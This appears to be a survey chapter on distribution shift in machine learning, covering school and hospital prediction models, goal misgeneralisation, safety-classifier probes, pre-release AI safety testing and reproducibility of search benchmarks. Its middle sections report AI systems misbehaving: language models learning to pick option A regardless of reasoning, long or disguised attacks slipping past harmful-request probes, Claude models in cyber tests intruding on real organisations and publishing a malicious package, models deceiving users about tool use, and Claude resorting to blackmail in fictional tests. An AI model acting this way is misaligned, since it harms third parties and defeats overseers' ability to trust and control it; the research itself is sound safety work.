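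Outcomes take four years to observe, so nobody could have deployed such a model until the 2006 group had graduated. Esbenshade and colleagues therefore give most weight to students who entered ninth grade after that group graduated. In a drift matrix for this problem, the relevant scores begin four columns to the right of the diagonal.

Over 14 years that included a pandemic, the AUROC of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, fell from 0.85 to 0.84. XGBoost's fell from 0.86 to 0.83, and logistic regression's from 0.86 to 0.78. Retraining might not have helped much. When Esbenshade and colleagues trained a new model on each year's students and tested it on students four years younger, these three methods had AUROCs between 0.8 and 0.9, about the same range as the old models.

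Logistic regression, the simplest of the three methods, held up worst over time in the graduation study, whereas the simple method in Lee and colleagues' study held up best. The order changed even within the graduation study. When the training data covered three years of students instead of one, logistic regression's lowest score was 0.82, slightly above the others' lowest scores of about 0.80. A model's complexity is therefore a poor guide to how well it will hold up over time.

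*Non-Overlapping Leave Future Out Validation (NOLFO)* gives two possible reasons for the stability. Many inputs compared students with others in the same year, so a general rise in grades or absences would have had little effect on those inputs. And AUROC depends only on ranking, so it would not have changed if every student's chance of graduating had fallen equally. After such a fall, a school that offers help to the 50 students most at risk could still use the model, but a school that helps everyone whose predicted risk is above 20% would first need to check the model's calibration.

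Esbenshade and colleagues also trained separate models for four large districts. In one district, AUROC fell quickly, even during the years the training data came from, a decline that the average did not show. They note that rapid decay is a particular danger with small datasets, such as a single district's, yet small districts are the least likely to have enough years of records to test for it.

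## Testing learned goals and safety classifiers on unfamiliar inputs

The models described so far mostly failed after a shift by making more mistakes. A system that takes actions, such as a game-playing program, can also keep its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Tests on familiar data don't reveal it, because the wrong goal leads to the same behaviour on that data as the right one.

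### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem with a simple video game called CoinRun. The researchers trained a program (the agent) by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places that the agent could reach, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

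Nothing in the training data favoured the coin over the end of the level. Let R(τ) be the reward for collecting the coin in an attempt τ, and R′(τ) a reward for reaching the right-hand end. In the training levels,

$$R(\tau)=R'(\tau)\quad\text{for every attempt }\tau.$$

An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs right therefore earn the same reward in training, and more levels of the same kind would not separate them. The goal the agent learns then depends on which is easier to learn, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that running right was easier. Moving the coin caused a covariate shift, because it changed only the layout of the levels and the coin was still worth 10 points.

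Real training data usually include a few cases that separate the two goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses α for the share of such cases in training and β for their share in deployment. The danger is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. If α is 0.1% and β is 90%, an agent that fails all of these cases and no others would score 99.9% on held-out training levels and 10% in deployment.

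Even the score after the shift can be misleading, because an agent can succeed by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, since an agent crossing the level often runs into the coin. A tester should therefore compare the score with this accidental rate, and record separately whether the agent got through the level and whether it collected the coin.

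Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralisation formally, in a way that distinguishes it from a loss of skill. They compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. The first is that the agent is pursuing some reward R, with a prior η(R) that gives the weight of each possible reward:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

The second, p_dev(τ), is a similar average over fixed rules for choosing actions, with no goal assumed. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) but the agent earns little reward. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments, so testers usually rely on experiments.

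Several wrong goals can fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have learned to run right or to run to the wall. To find out which, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, which is good evidence that it had learned to run right.

### The same failure in language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, created a similar test for language models. They turned school maths problems into questions with four options and trained models on them by reinforcement learning, always making option A the correct answer. Every rewarded answer was correct, but a model could reach it by solving the problem or just by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

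After this training, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right, down from 82%. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, compared with 67% when it had trained on shuffled answers. If A was correct for a quarter of the test questions, these are the highest scores possible for models that chose A so often. Llama, for example, could get at most 25% right by choosing A and another 6% from its other answers. The scores therefore reflect how often the models chose A, and we can learn almost nothing from them about the models' ability at maths.

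The models' written reasoning shows that some of this ability remained. In 29% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers, the reasoning reached the correct number but the model chose a wrong option. This happened in only 0.2% of answers after training with shuffled options. The exact frequency is uncertain. For Qwen2.5-3B, an automatic check of the final number found the mismatch in 19% of answers, while a language model judge found it in 66%. Larger Qwen models mostly did not learn the shortcut, but Mishra and colleagues found that size alone did not determine which models learned it.

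Further training with shuffled answers repaired some of the models. But on 50 questions from other subjects, two of the three retrained versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time. Developers should therefore also test a repaired model on tasks that weren't used for the repair.

### Classifiers that detect harmful requests

AI companies also use separate classifiers to detect harmful requests, and these can fail when real prompts differ from the training examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed classifiers to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The classifiers are probes, small models that take as input the numbers Gemini computes internally while it processes a prompt. Gemini computes these anyway, so a probe adds far less computation than a second language model that checks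 every prompt.

The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts only, because training on long ones takes a lot of compute. They then tested the probes on short attacks of under 10,000 tokens and on much longer prompts, some about a million tokens long. The table compares some of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to do the same job.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
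|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest scores only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Redesigned probe, highest average over a short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

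The linear probe gives each token a score and averages the scores, so a harmful request barely changes the average for a very long prompt. The attention probe gives some tokens more weight, but it also missed most long attacks. Using only the highest scores avoids this problem but causes false alarms, probably because a million harmless tokens are likely to include a few with high scores.

The redesigned probe averages the scores within each window of 10 tokens and uses the highest average. If token j has score $v_j$ and weight $\alpha_j$, the prompt's score is

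$$\max_t\;\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}.$$

Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't lower this maximum, and a single unusual token has less influence than it would alone. The probe missed 3% of long attacks, even though it wasn't trained on long prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts did slightly better, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

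The threshold may explain part of the original attention probe's failure. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds using short prompts, and the attention probe then flagged very few long prompts of any kind, as it would if all long prompts received low scores. As with the police face search, error rates at a single threshold can't show whether the probe also ranked the prompts badly.

The redesigned probe still missed 26% of attacks in conversations with several turns, even though its training data included such conversations, and 42% of attacks that the researchers had deliberately disguised. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% of prompts where the probe was least certain, and the probe for the rest, gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, but the margins of error were wide.

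### Simulated tests with real consequences

A safety test can also differ from deployment in ways that change how a model behaves. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests of its Claude models. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In seven runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed.

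Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time it considered them closer to operational failures, because models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward dismissing evidence that the systems were real, and that the models had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

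To find out what the models' behaviour depended on, researchers restarted them from points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw, much as Langosco and colleagues had moved the coin. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was a real company, and continued to engage with the company's system in 69% of reruns. More evidence that the company was real only reduced this rate to 67%. A notice that access was forbidden reduced it to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7's behaviour depended much more on whether it seemed to have permission than on whether the target was real.

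Pre-release tests had not revealed how serious the problem was. None of the cybersecurity tests had paired conflicting signs about whether the environment was simulated with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic found no single root cause but suggests that training may have contributed. Many of its training environments are simulated, so a model that concludes during training that it is in a simulation is usually right, just as running right always led to the coin when the CoinRun agent was trained.

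Anthropic later built simulated versions of the incidents to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated. The results are good evidence that the newer models behave better in this test, but don't measure how often any of the models would cause harm on real systems. The rates may also be too high because the automated tester tried to provoke harmful behaviour.

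### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from conversations with an earlier model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI did this. OpenAI cut off each conversation after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 types of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. OpenAI used the share of replies with each type to predict how often it would occur after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

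The method was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Of the 13 problems whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the new method predicted the direction correctly for 12 and the existing tests for 7. With so few cases, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 64% to 100% for the new method and 25% to 81% for the existing tests.

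Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the new method was no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But it was more accurate for eight of the 11 problems whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest error was for a problem in which the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had performed a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

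Most of the largest forecast errors came from pipeline shift (differences between the simulation and the real system, such as how tools responded) rather than from changes in what users wrote. If the simulation had reproduced the real system perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested, which matters because recognising a test could change its behaviour. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of examples from each group of conventional tests.

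Tests are harder to build when a model uses tools, because the results depend on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses in coding tasks. When this model had the original code and examples of past responses, a third model could no longer tell the simulated runs from real ones.

Researchers outside the company can apply the method to WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. That is accurate enough to estimate roughly which problems are common, although the comparison covered only OpenAI's models.

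### Can training and testing cover every condition?

Researchers disagree about how far wider training coverage can prevent these failures. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere, so training doesn't have to include every position. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze game where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on location.

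Broader training data has also helped language models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame gaps in safety training for Claude 4 models sometimes resorting to blackmail in fictional tests where they could use tools. That training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Adding tool descriptions to the chats improved behaviour in the tests, even though the model never needed the tools in those chats.

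The type of training example also mattered. Training on about 10,000 examples similar to the tests reduced the rate of harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues achieved the same improvement with a much smaller set of chats in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas. The model trained on these chats also did better on a broader set of safety tests. Training on examples close to the test can therefore lower the measured rate without making the model much safer elsewhere.

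*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that two goals can produce identical behaviour throughout training and different behaviour later, so observing a system in training may not be enough to predict what it will do. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigates whether knowing an agent's training history would improve such predictions. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested scenarios, and that developers can't train on every possible scenario.

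Tests can miss rare failures even when future conversations resemble past ones. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to cause failures and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. But when a new model can do things that earlier models couldn't, old conversations may contain nothing that would prompt it to use those abilities.

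Wider coverage has worked best when developers knew what would vary, such as the position of the coin or the presence of tools. It is much less reliable for conditions nobody has thought of, like the combination that led to the Claude incidents. For those conditions, developers also need safeguards that limit the harm a model can do when it behaves badly. Anthropic believes that isolating the test environments from the internet, as intended, would have prevented the incidents.

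## Separating a year's change in the world from a change in the data pipeline

When developers move a model from stored records to live ones, time has passed and the data also reach the model by a different route. If performance drops, they need to know which change caused the drop before choosing a remedy. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) separated the two effects for a model at the University of Michigan's hospital, and other organisations that keep both live and stored data can copy the procedure.

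### Three datasets and one fixed model

The model predicts which inpatients will develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals and often causes illness after antibiotic treatment. It is a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a patient has received a certain drug. The researchers trained it on about 176,000 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017 and then kept it fixed.

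The training data came from a research data warehouse, a database that stores copies of patient records for later analysis. New records took a day to a week to arrive, which was too slow for daily predictions. The team built a second pipeline that supplied current medications, vital signs and locations within eight hours. From July 2020 to June 2021, the model used this live pipeline to score patients every day, but clinicians didn't see the scores. If they had acted on a correct warning and prevented an infection, the warning would have looked like a false alarm.

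AUROC was 0.778 on the warehouse records for 2019–20 (157 infections in 25,341 stays) and 0.767 on the live data for 2020–21 (188 infections in 26,864 stays). This difference of 0.011, the performance gap, combines the effect of a new year with that of a new pipeline.

The decisive step was to extract 2020–21 again. Once the year's records had reached the warehouse, Ötles and colleagues pulled the same stays through the old pipeline and scored them with the same model. Let A be the AUROC, with W for the warehouse and L for the live pipeline. Then

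$$\underbrace{A^{W}_{2019\text{–}20}-A^{L}_{2020\text{–}21}}_{\text{performance gap}}=\underbrace{\big(A^{W}_{2019\text{–}20}-A^{W}_{2020\text{–}21}\big)}_{\text{time}}+\underbrace{\big(A^{W}_{2020\text{–}21}-A^{L}_{2020\text{–}21}\big)}_{\text{pipeline}}$$

The two parts always add up to the whole gap because the re-extracted score is subtracted in one and added in the other. AUROC on the re-extracted data was 0.783, so time accounts for 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005 of the gap, a slight improvement, and the pipeline accounts for 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016.

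The same method works for any measure of performance. Ötles and colleagues also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for an infected patient and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

They used each patient's highest score during the stay as p. A lower Brier score is better, so the subtraction is reversed to make a positive number still mean worse performance.

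| Measure | 2019–20, warehouse | 2020–21, warehouse | 2020–21, live | Loss from time | Loss from pipeline | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 | −0.005 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Brier score | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.026 |

The pipeline accounts for the whole loss in AUROC, but time accounts for almost all of the loss in the Brier score.

The Brier scores are poor for such a rare infection. A model that gave every patient the average risk of 0.6% would have had a Brier score of about 0.006 in 2019–20. The model's scores were therefore much too high to use as probabilities, although Ötles and colleagues call its calibration fair. Infected patients made up only 0.7% of the total in 2020–21, so they could have contributed at most 0.007 to the Brier score. Most of the increase of 0.023 must have come from higher scores for patients who never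 became infected. When scores rise for all patients, a fixed threshold produces more false alarms. The share of flagged patients who had the infection fell from 3.6% in the 2019–20 records to 2.6% in the live data.

### Swapping inputs to find the cause

To find out what to repair in the pipeline that had reduced AUROC, Ötles and colleagues ran a feature-swap test. They replaced one group of inputs in the live data with the warehouse's values for the same patients and days, and scored the patients again. Then they restored the live values and swapped the next group. The test was slow to compute, so they ran it only on data from July to 21 December 2020, when AUROC on the live data was 0.769.

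| Inputs taken from the warehouse | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Medications from earlier hospital stays | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Medications in the current stay | 0.774 | +0.005 |
| Locations within the hospital | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Earlier diagnoses | 0.767 | −0.002 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

Medication history made the largest difference, even though a patient's past should be the same in both pipelines. The warehouse was several days behind, so the live pipeline had to fill in the most recent history from other tables. It also relied on a code to decide which earlier visits counted as hospital stays, and staff can revise that code later.

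The published results have no confidence intervals. The small negative changes give a rough idea of how much AUROC can vary by chance, and the change for medication history is six times as large as the largest of them. The gains can't be added up, because two groups of inputs may contain the same information. Swapping one group at a time can also miss a problem that appears only when two groups are wrong together.

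### Backdated entries, late records and failed runs

The stored record of a given moment can look complete even though the live record was nearly empty at that moment. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a nurse who enters a wound observation at 10:13 and dates it 8:20, when she saw the patient. A model that ran at 9:00 could not have used the observation, but a researcher who later selects everything dated before 9:00 will include it.

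Laboratory results cause the same problem because each has several timestamps. A positive test for bacteria often arrives more than a day after a nurse draws the blood. Albu and colleagues recommend using the time of the result when the test is an input to the model, and the time of the blood sample when the test helps define the outcome. Other records change after staff first enter them. At Michigan, doctors often cancelled or altered medication orders, so the team began using records of the drugs patients received, which were more stable.

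Backdating can greatly inflate a model's test score. *EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in the records of 131,007 patients from MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital. The models predicted, six hours after admission, whether a patient would die in hospital or within about a day of leaving. Hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes after discharge, but one version of the data dated all of the stay's diagnoses to the moment of admission. A model trained and tested on this version had an AUROC of 0.965. The same model scored 0.642 when tested on only the information available at six hours. A model trained on properly filtered records reached 0.829, so backdating had made the model worse as well as making its score misleading.

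This error was deliberately severe, and nothing so large happened at Michigan, but it shows that a model may be unable to match its warehouse score in live use. If part of the 0.783 came from information that staff entered too late for a live prediction, then the warehouse score was too high, and no repair to the pipeline can recover that part of the loss. Other differences were ordinary faults. The two Michigan pipelines received the same patient locations but translated them into different codes, which the team could fix by using the same software to process both.

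Failed runs are easier to identify. The live pipeline produced no scores on 10 of the 356 days, and a problem with the feed of admissions data delayed some records between mid-December and February. Ötles and colleagues compared each patient's highest score from the two pipelines, so a patient whose risk peaked on a failed day would have a live score that was too low. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.9. In 46 stays the scores differed by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 41 of those stays included many days when the pipeline failed.

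### How certain is the Michigan result?

Ötles and colleagues conclude that the pipeline, not time, caused most of the performance gap. Their AUROC estimates are consistent with this, but the 95% confidence interval for the total gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so the live model may have ranked patients as well as before, or even better. With fewer than 200 infections in each year, a few unusual patients can change AUROC noticeably.

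The data might support a firmer answer about the pipeline. The researchers calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result on many random resamples of the patients. They resampled each dataset separately, which is right for comparing two years with different patients. But the pipeline comparison has the same patients in both datasets, so resampling them together would cancel out much of the random variation in who became infected.

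By a rough calculation, treating the two 2020–21 datasets as independent gives the pipeline loss of 0.016 a margin of error of about ±0.044. If the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.9 across resamples, as the patients' scores do, the margin shrinks to about ±0.014 and the loss is just distinguishable from zero. Yang and colleagues resampled the same patients for every version of their data.

The estimate for time is also hard to generalise, because the COVID-19 pandemic began in the middle of the comparison. AUROC was generally higher during the pandemic than before it. Ötles and colleagues suggest that stricter precautions prevented infections within the hospital, so that more of the remaining cases were patients who had brought the bacterium with them, and those are easier to predict. This could have hidden an ordinary decline. In 2018–19, the model's AUROC on warehouse data was 0.794,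 so it had fallen by 0.016 in the following year without any change of pipeline. That is as large as the estimated pipeline loss a year later. (The 2018–19 score may be slightly too high, because the team had used data from 2018 when deciding which rare inputs to drop.)

The split doesn't fully separate time from pipeline either. In 2019–20 the researchers selected patients by a classification code, while the live pipeline used the hospital's daily list of occupied beds. They re-extracted data for the patients on the live list, so any effect of the new selection rule is counted under time, although the rule is a change in the pipeline.

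The Brier score result is much more secure. Its 95% intervals on warehouse data were 0.161 to 0.165 for 2019–20 and 0.184 to 0.188 for 2020–21, so the change is very unlikely to be due to chance.

None of these measures shows whether the model helps patients. In 2023 the hospital used a version of it to guide hand-washing and antibiotic reviews. *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI* (Tang, Shepard and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.822 for patients admitted in 2021. After the hospital introduced the programme, infections fell from 5.76 to 5.65 per 10,000 patient-days, which was not statistically significant, but doctors used less of three antibiotics.

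### A change of record system in Boston

The pipeline can matter far more when a hospital replaces its record system. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, studied such a change in MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database. In 2008 the hospital's intensive-care units moved from CareVue to MetaVision, which used new codes for every measurement. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model trained on item 211 received no heart rates after the switch, even though nurses were still measuring them.

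Nestor and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from 181 measurements taken in the first 24 hours. For each year from 2003, they trained new models on data from all the earlier years. They did this first with the original codes, then with codes that experts had grouped into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes became the same input. The table shows the average yearly AUROC and the largest drop from the first test year to any later one. The LSTM and GRU-D are neural networks for sequential data.

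| Model | Average, original codes | Average, grouped | Largest drop, original codes | Largest drop, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The patients and their outcomes were the same in both versions, so a change in the patients can't explain why the random forest's largest drop shrank from 0.29 to 0.06. Most of the model's loss came from the codes. The exact share is uncertain because grouping also combined different ways of measuring the same thing and left fewer gaps in the data, which would probably have helped even without a new system.

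A random split hid most of the problem because it put examples from both systems in the training data. With the original codes, the random forest's AUROC was 0.82 on a random split and averaged 0.76 on later years. With grouped codes, they were 0.86 and 0.85.

Unlike the Michigan team, Nestor and colleagues could not obtain the third dataset. CareVue never recorded the patients who came after the switch, so nobody can extract their data through the old pipeline.

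### Live tests that reverse a ranking

A difference between stored and live data can also change which model looks best. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand* (Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) describes two models built for University College London Hospitals to predict which patients will need intensive care after planned surgery. The simpler model used routine data such as laboratory results and the type of operation, and the fuller model added the booking form and the notes from patients' assessments before surgery.

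On stored records from May to December 2023, the simpler model had an AUROC of 0.91 and the fuller one 0.92. Both scored 0.88 in a three-week live test in spring 2024. The researchers added up the predictions to forecast how many beds each of three hospital sites would need. On stored records, the fuller model's forecasts were at least as good as the simpler model's at every site, but in the live test the simpler model's were better at all three.

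Staff had filled in 85–95% of the booking and assessment fields in the stored records, but only 45–55% in the live data. This affected the hospital's existing system, which counts the beds that staff have requested in advance, even more than the models. At the largest site, its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 0.96 beds a day on stored records, lower than either model's, but 1.64 in the live test, compared with 1.28 for the simpler model. An evaluation based only on stored records would have favoured keeping the existing system.

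Hunter and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to incomplete data rather than changes over time. This is plausible because fields were missing and both models had been stable over the eight months of stored test data. But the live test included only 710 operations and 81 admissions to intensive care. The admission rate had also fallen from 16.5% to 11.4%, so the patients may have differed too. Extracting the data for the same three weeks again a few months later would have shown how much of the drop disappeared once staff had completed the records.

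Researchers can easily mistake a change in the data pipeline for a change in the world, or the reverse. *From prediction to practice* describes a model for predicting missed MRI appointments, whose AUROC was 0.65 in validation and 0.61 in a silent live test. The paper attributes part of the drop to changes in the data over time. The model's most useful input was an appointment reason of "None Given", which fell from about 13–15% of appointments to 5–6%. The patients may have changed, or staff may have started filling in the field more often.

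### Forecasts that used revised figures

The same problem occurs outside hospitals whenever someone revises published data. Google researchers reported that an AI system forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season with 11% less error than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). But the AI system received the corrected figures from the end of the season, whereas the CDC's forecasters had worked with the figures available each week.

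*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) groups the forecasts by how much the latest available figure was later revised. Where it changed by at most 1%, the two methods had the same error. Where it changed by more than 25%, the AI system's error was 31% lower. This is strong evidence that the revised figures explain nearly all of the AI system's 11% advantage. The method may still be good, since an updated version competed live the following season and came first for all three diseases it forecast.

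### Records to keep

These comparisons are only possible if someone has saved the right data beforehand. Ötles and colleagues would like databases that can show their contents at any past moment, as Netflix built for its own data. A cheaper option is to save what the model received and produced, along with enough information to extract the same cases again:

- The fixed model, and every version of the code that prepares its inputs.
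- The live inputs exactly as they arrived, with the time and score of each prediction and a log of failed runs.
- The list of people the model scored and the rule that selected them. Otherwise a later extraction may return a different group.
- Two times for each value, one for when the event happened and one for when the model could first have used it. Corrections should be new entries that leave the old value in place.
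- A dated snapshot of every extraction from the warehouse, together with the query that produced it.
- The outcomes, with the definition in force at the time.

The second extraction should wait until the records have mostly stopped changing. At Michigan, most changes came within 30 days of discharge. Before relying on either extraction, a team can run a check that Albu and colleagues recommend. The team processes a completed hospital stay all at once, then again step by step as if the stay were still in progress, and confirms that both runs give the model identical inputs at each prediction time. This catches mistakes in the processing code but not entries that staff have backdated, so the saved live inputs are still needed.

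A hospital replacing its record system should record some patients in both the old and new systems for a while. Once it switches the old one off, as happened in Boston, it can no longer measure the effect of the change by comparing records of the same patients.

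## Reproducing a published result after its evaluation data have changed

Researchers checking a published score may find that the benchmark's makers have since released a new version of the data. A reproduction repeats a study on the original data, and a replication repeats it on newly gathered data, such as ImageNetV2, a rebuilt test set of labelled photographs. Repeating a study on a reprocessed version of the original data is neither, so a different score is hard to interpret.

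### A search experiment repeated a year later

LongEval is a yearly research competition that tests how well search systems perform as web pages and queries change. Its web data come from snapshots of the French search engine Qwant. Each snapshot covers one month and contains web pages, queries that people typed, and relevance labels that the organisers estimate from users' clicks.

In *Simplified Longitudinal Retrieval Experiments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) rewrote two methods they had entered in the 2024 competition in simpler code and ran them on the 2025 release of the data. Both methods use labels from earlier snapshots to answer queries that people have typed before. Boosting changes a page's ranking according to whether it was relevant to the same query in the past. Relevance feedback expands the query with words typical of previously relevant pages.

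The 2025 LongEval release included the months used in 2024, but the organisers had processed the data differently. In the 2024 release, a web page received a new ID whenever its content changed. The 2025 release unified these IDs. The organisers had also combined similar queries, and the 2025 release contained 182,757 queries, many more than the 2024 release. Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues (2025), in *LongEval at CLEF 2025*, warn that these changes rule out direct comparisons with earlier releases.

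The researchers measured performance with nDCG@10, which rewards a system for putting relevant pages near the top of its first 10 results. If the page in position i has a label $\text{rel}_i$ of 0 (not relevant), 1 (relevant) or 2 (highly relevant), then

$$\text{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

and nDCG@10 divides this by the highest value that any ordering of the pages could achieve. Suppose two pages have a label of 1, all the others have 0, and a system puts the two in second and fifth place. Its DCG@10 is 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02. The best ordering would put them first and second, for a DCG@10 of 1.63, so the system's nDCG@10 is 0.62.

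Because the two releases contain different queries, Keller and colleagues also compared each method's lead over BM25. This is a standard formula that ranks pages by how often they contain the words of the query, with more weight for rare words. Let A be a method's average score and B be BM25's score on the old release, and let A′ and B′ be their scores in the re-run. Then

$$\text{effect ratio}=\frac{A'-B'}{A-B},\qquad \Delta\text{RI}=\frac{A-B}{B}-\frac{A'-B'}{B'}.$$

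ΔRI is the difference in relative improvement. A perfect reproduction would have an effect ratio of 1 and a ΔRI of 0. An effect ratio above 1 means the method's lead over BM25 grew, and a negative ΔRI means the lead grew as a share of BM25's score.

| Snapshot | Method | Original nDCG@10 | Re-run nDCG@10 | Effect ratio | ΔRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Boosting | 0.245 | 0.343 | 2.31 | −0.407 |
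| July 2022 | Relevance feedback | 0.229 | 0.351 | 3.23 | −0.535 |
| September 2022 | Boosting | 0.259 | 0.317 | 1.94 | −0.458 |
| September 2022 | Relevance feedback | 0.243 | 0.303 | 2.22 | −0.461 |
| January 2023 | Boosting | 0.234 | 0.445 | 4.93 | −0.522 |
| January 2023 | Relevance feedback | 0.231 | 0.386 | 3.69 | −0.312 |
| June 2023 | Boosting | 0.268 | 0.421 | 1.57 | 0.003 |
| June 2023 | Relevance feedback | 0.220 | 0.355 | 1.72 | −0.028 |
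| August 2023 | Boosting | 0.199 | 0.338 | 1.90 | −0.071 |
| August 2023 | Relevance feedback | 0.171 | 0.287 | 2.02 | −0.050 |

All ten scores rose, by between 0.06 and 0.21, and every change was statistically significant. If reproducing a result means matching the original numbers, this attempt failed, even though the methods did better than before.

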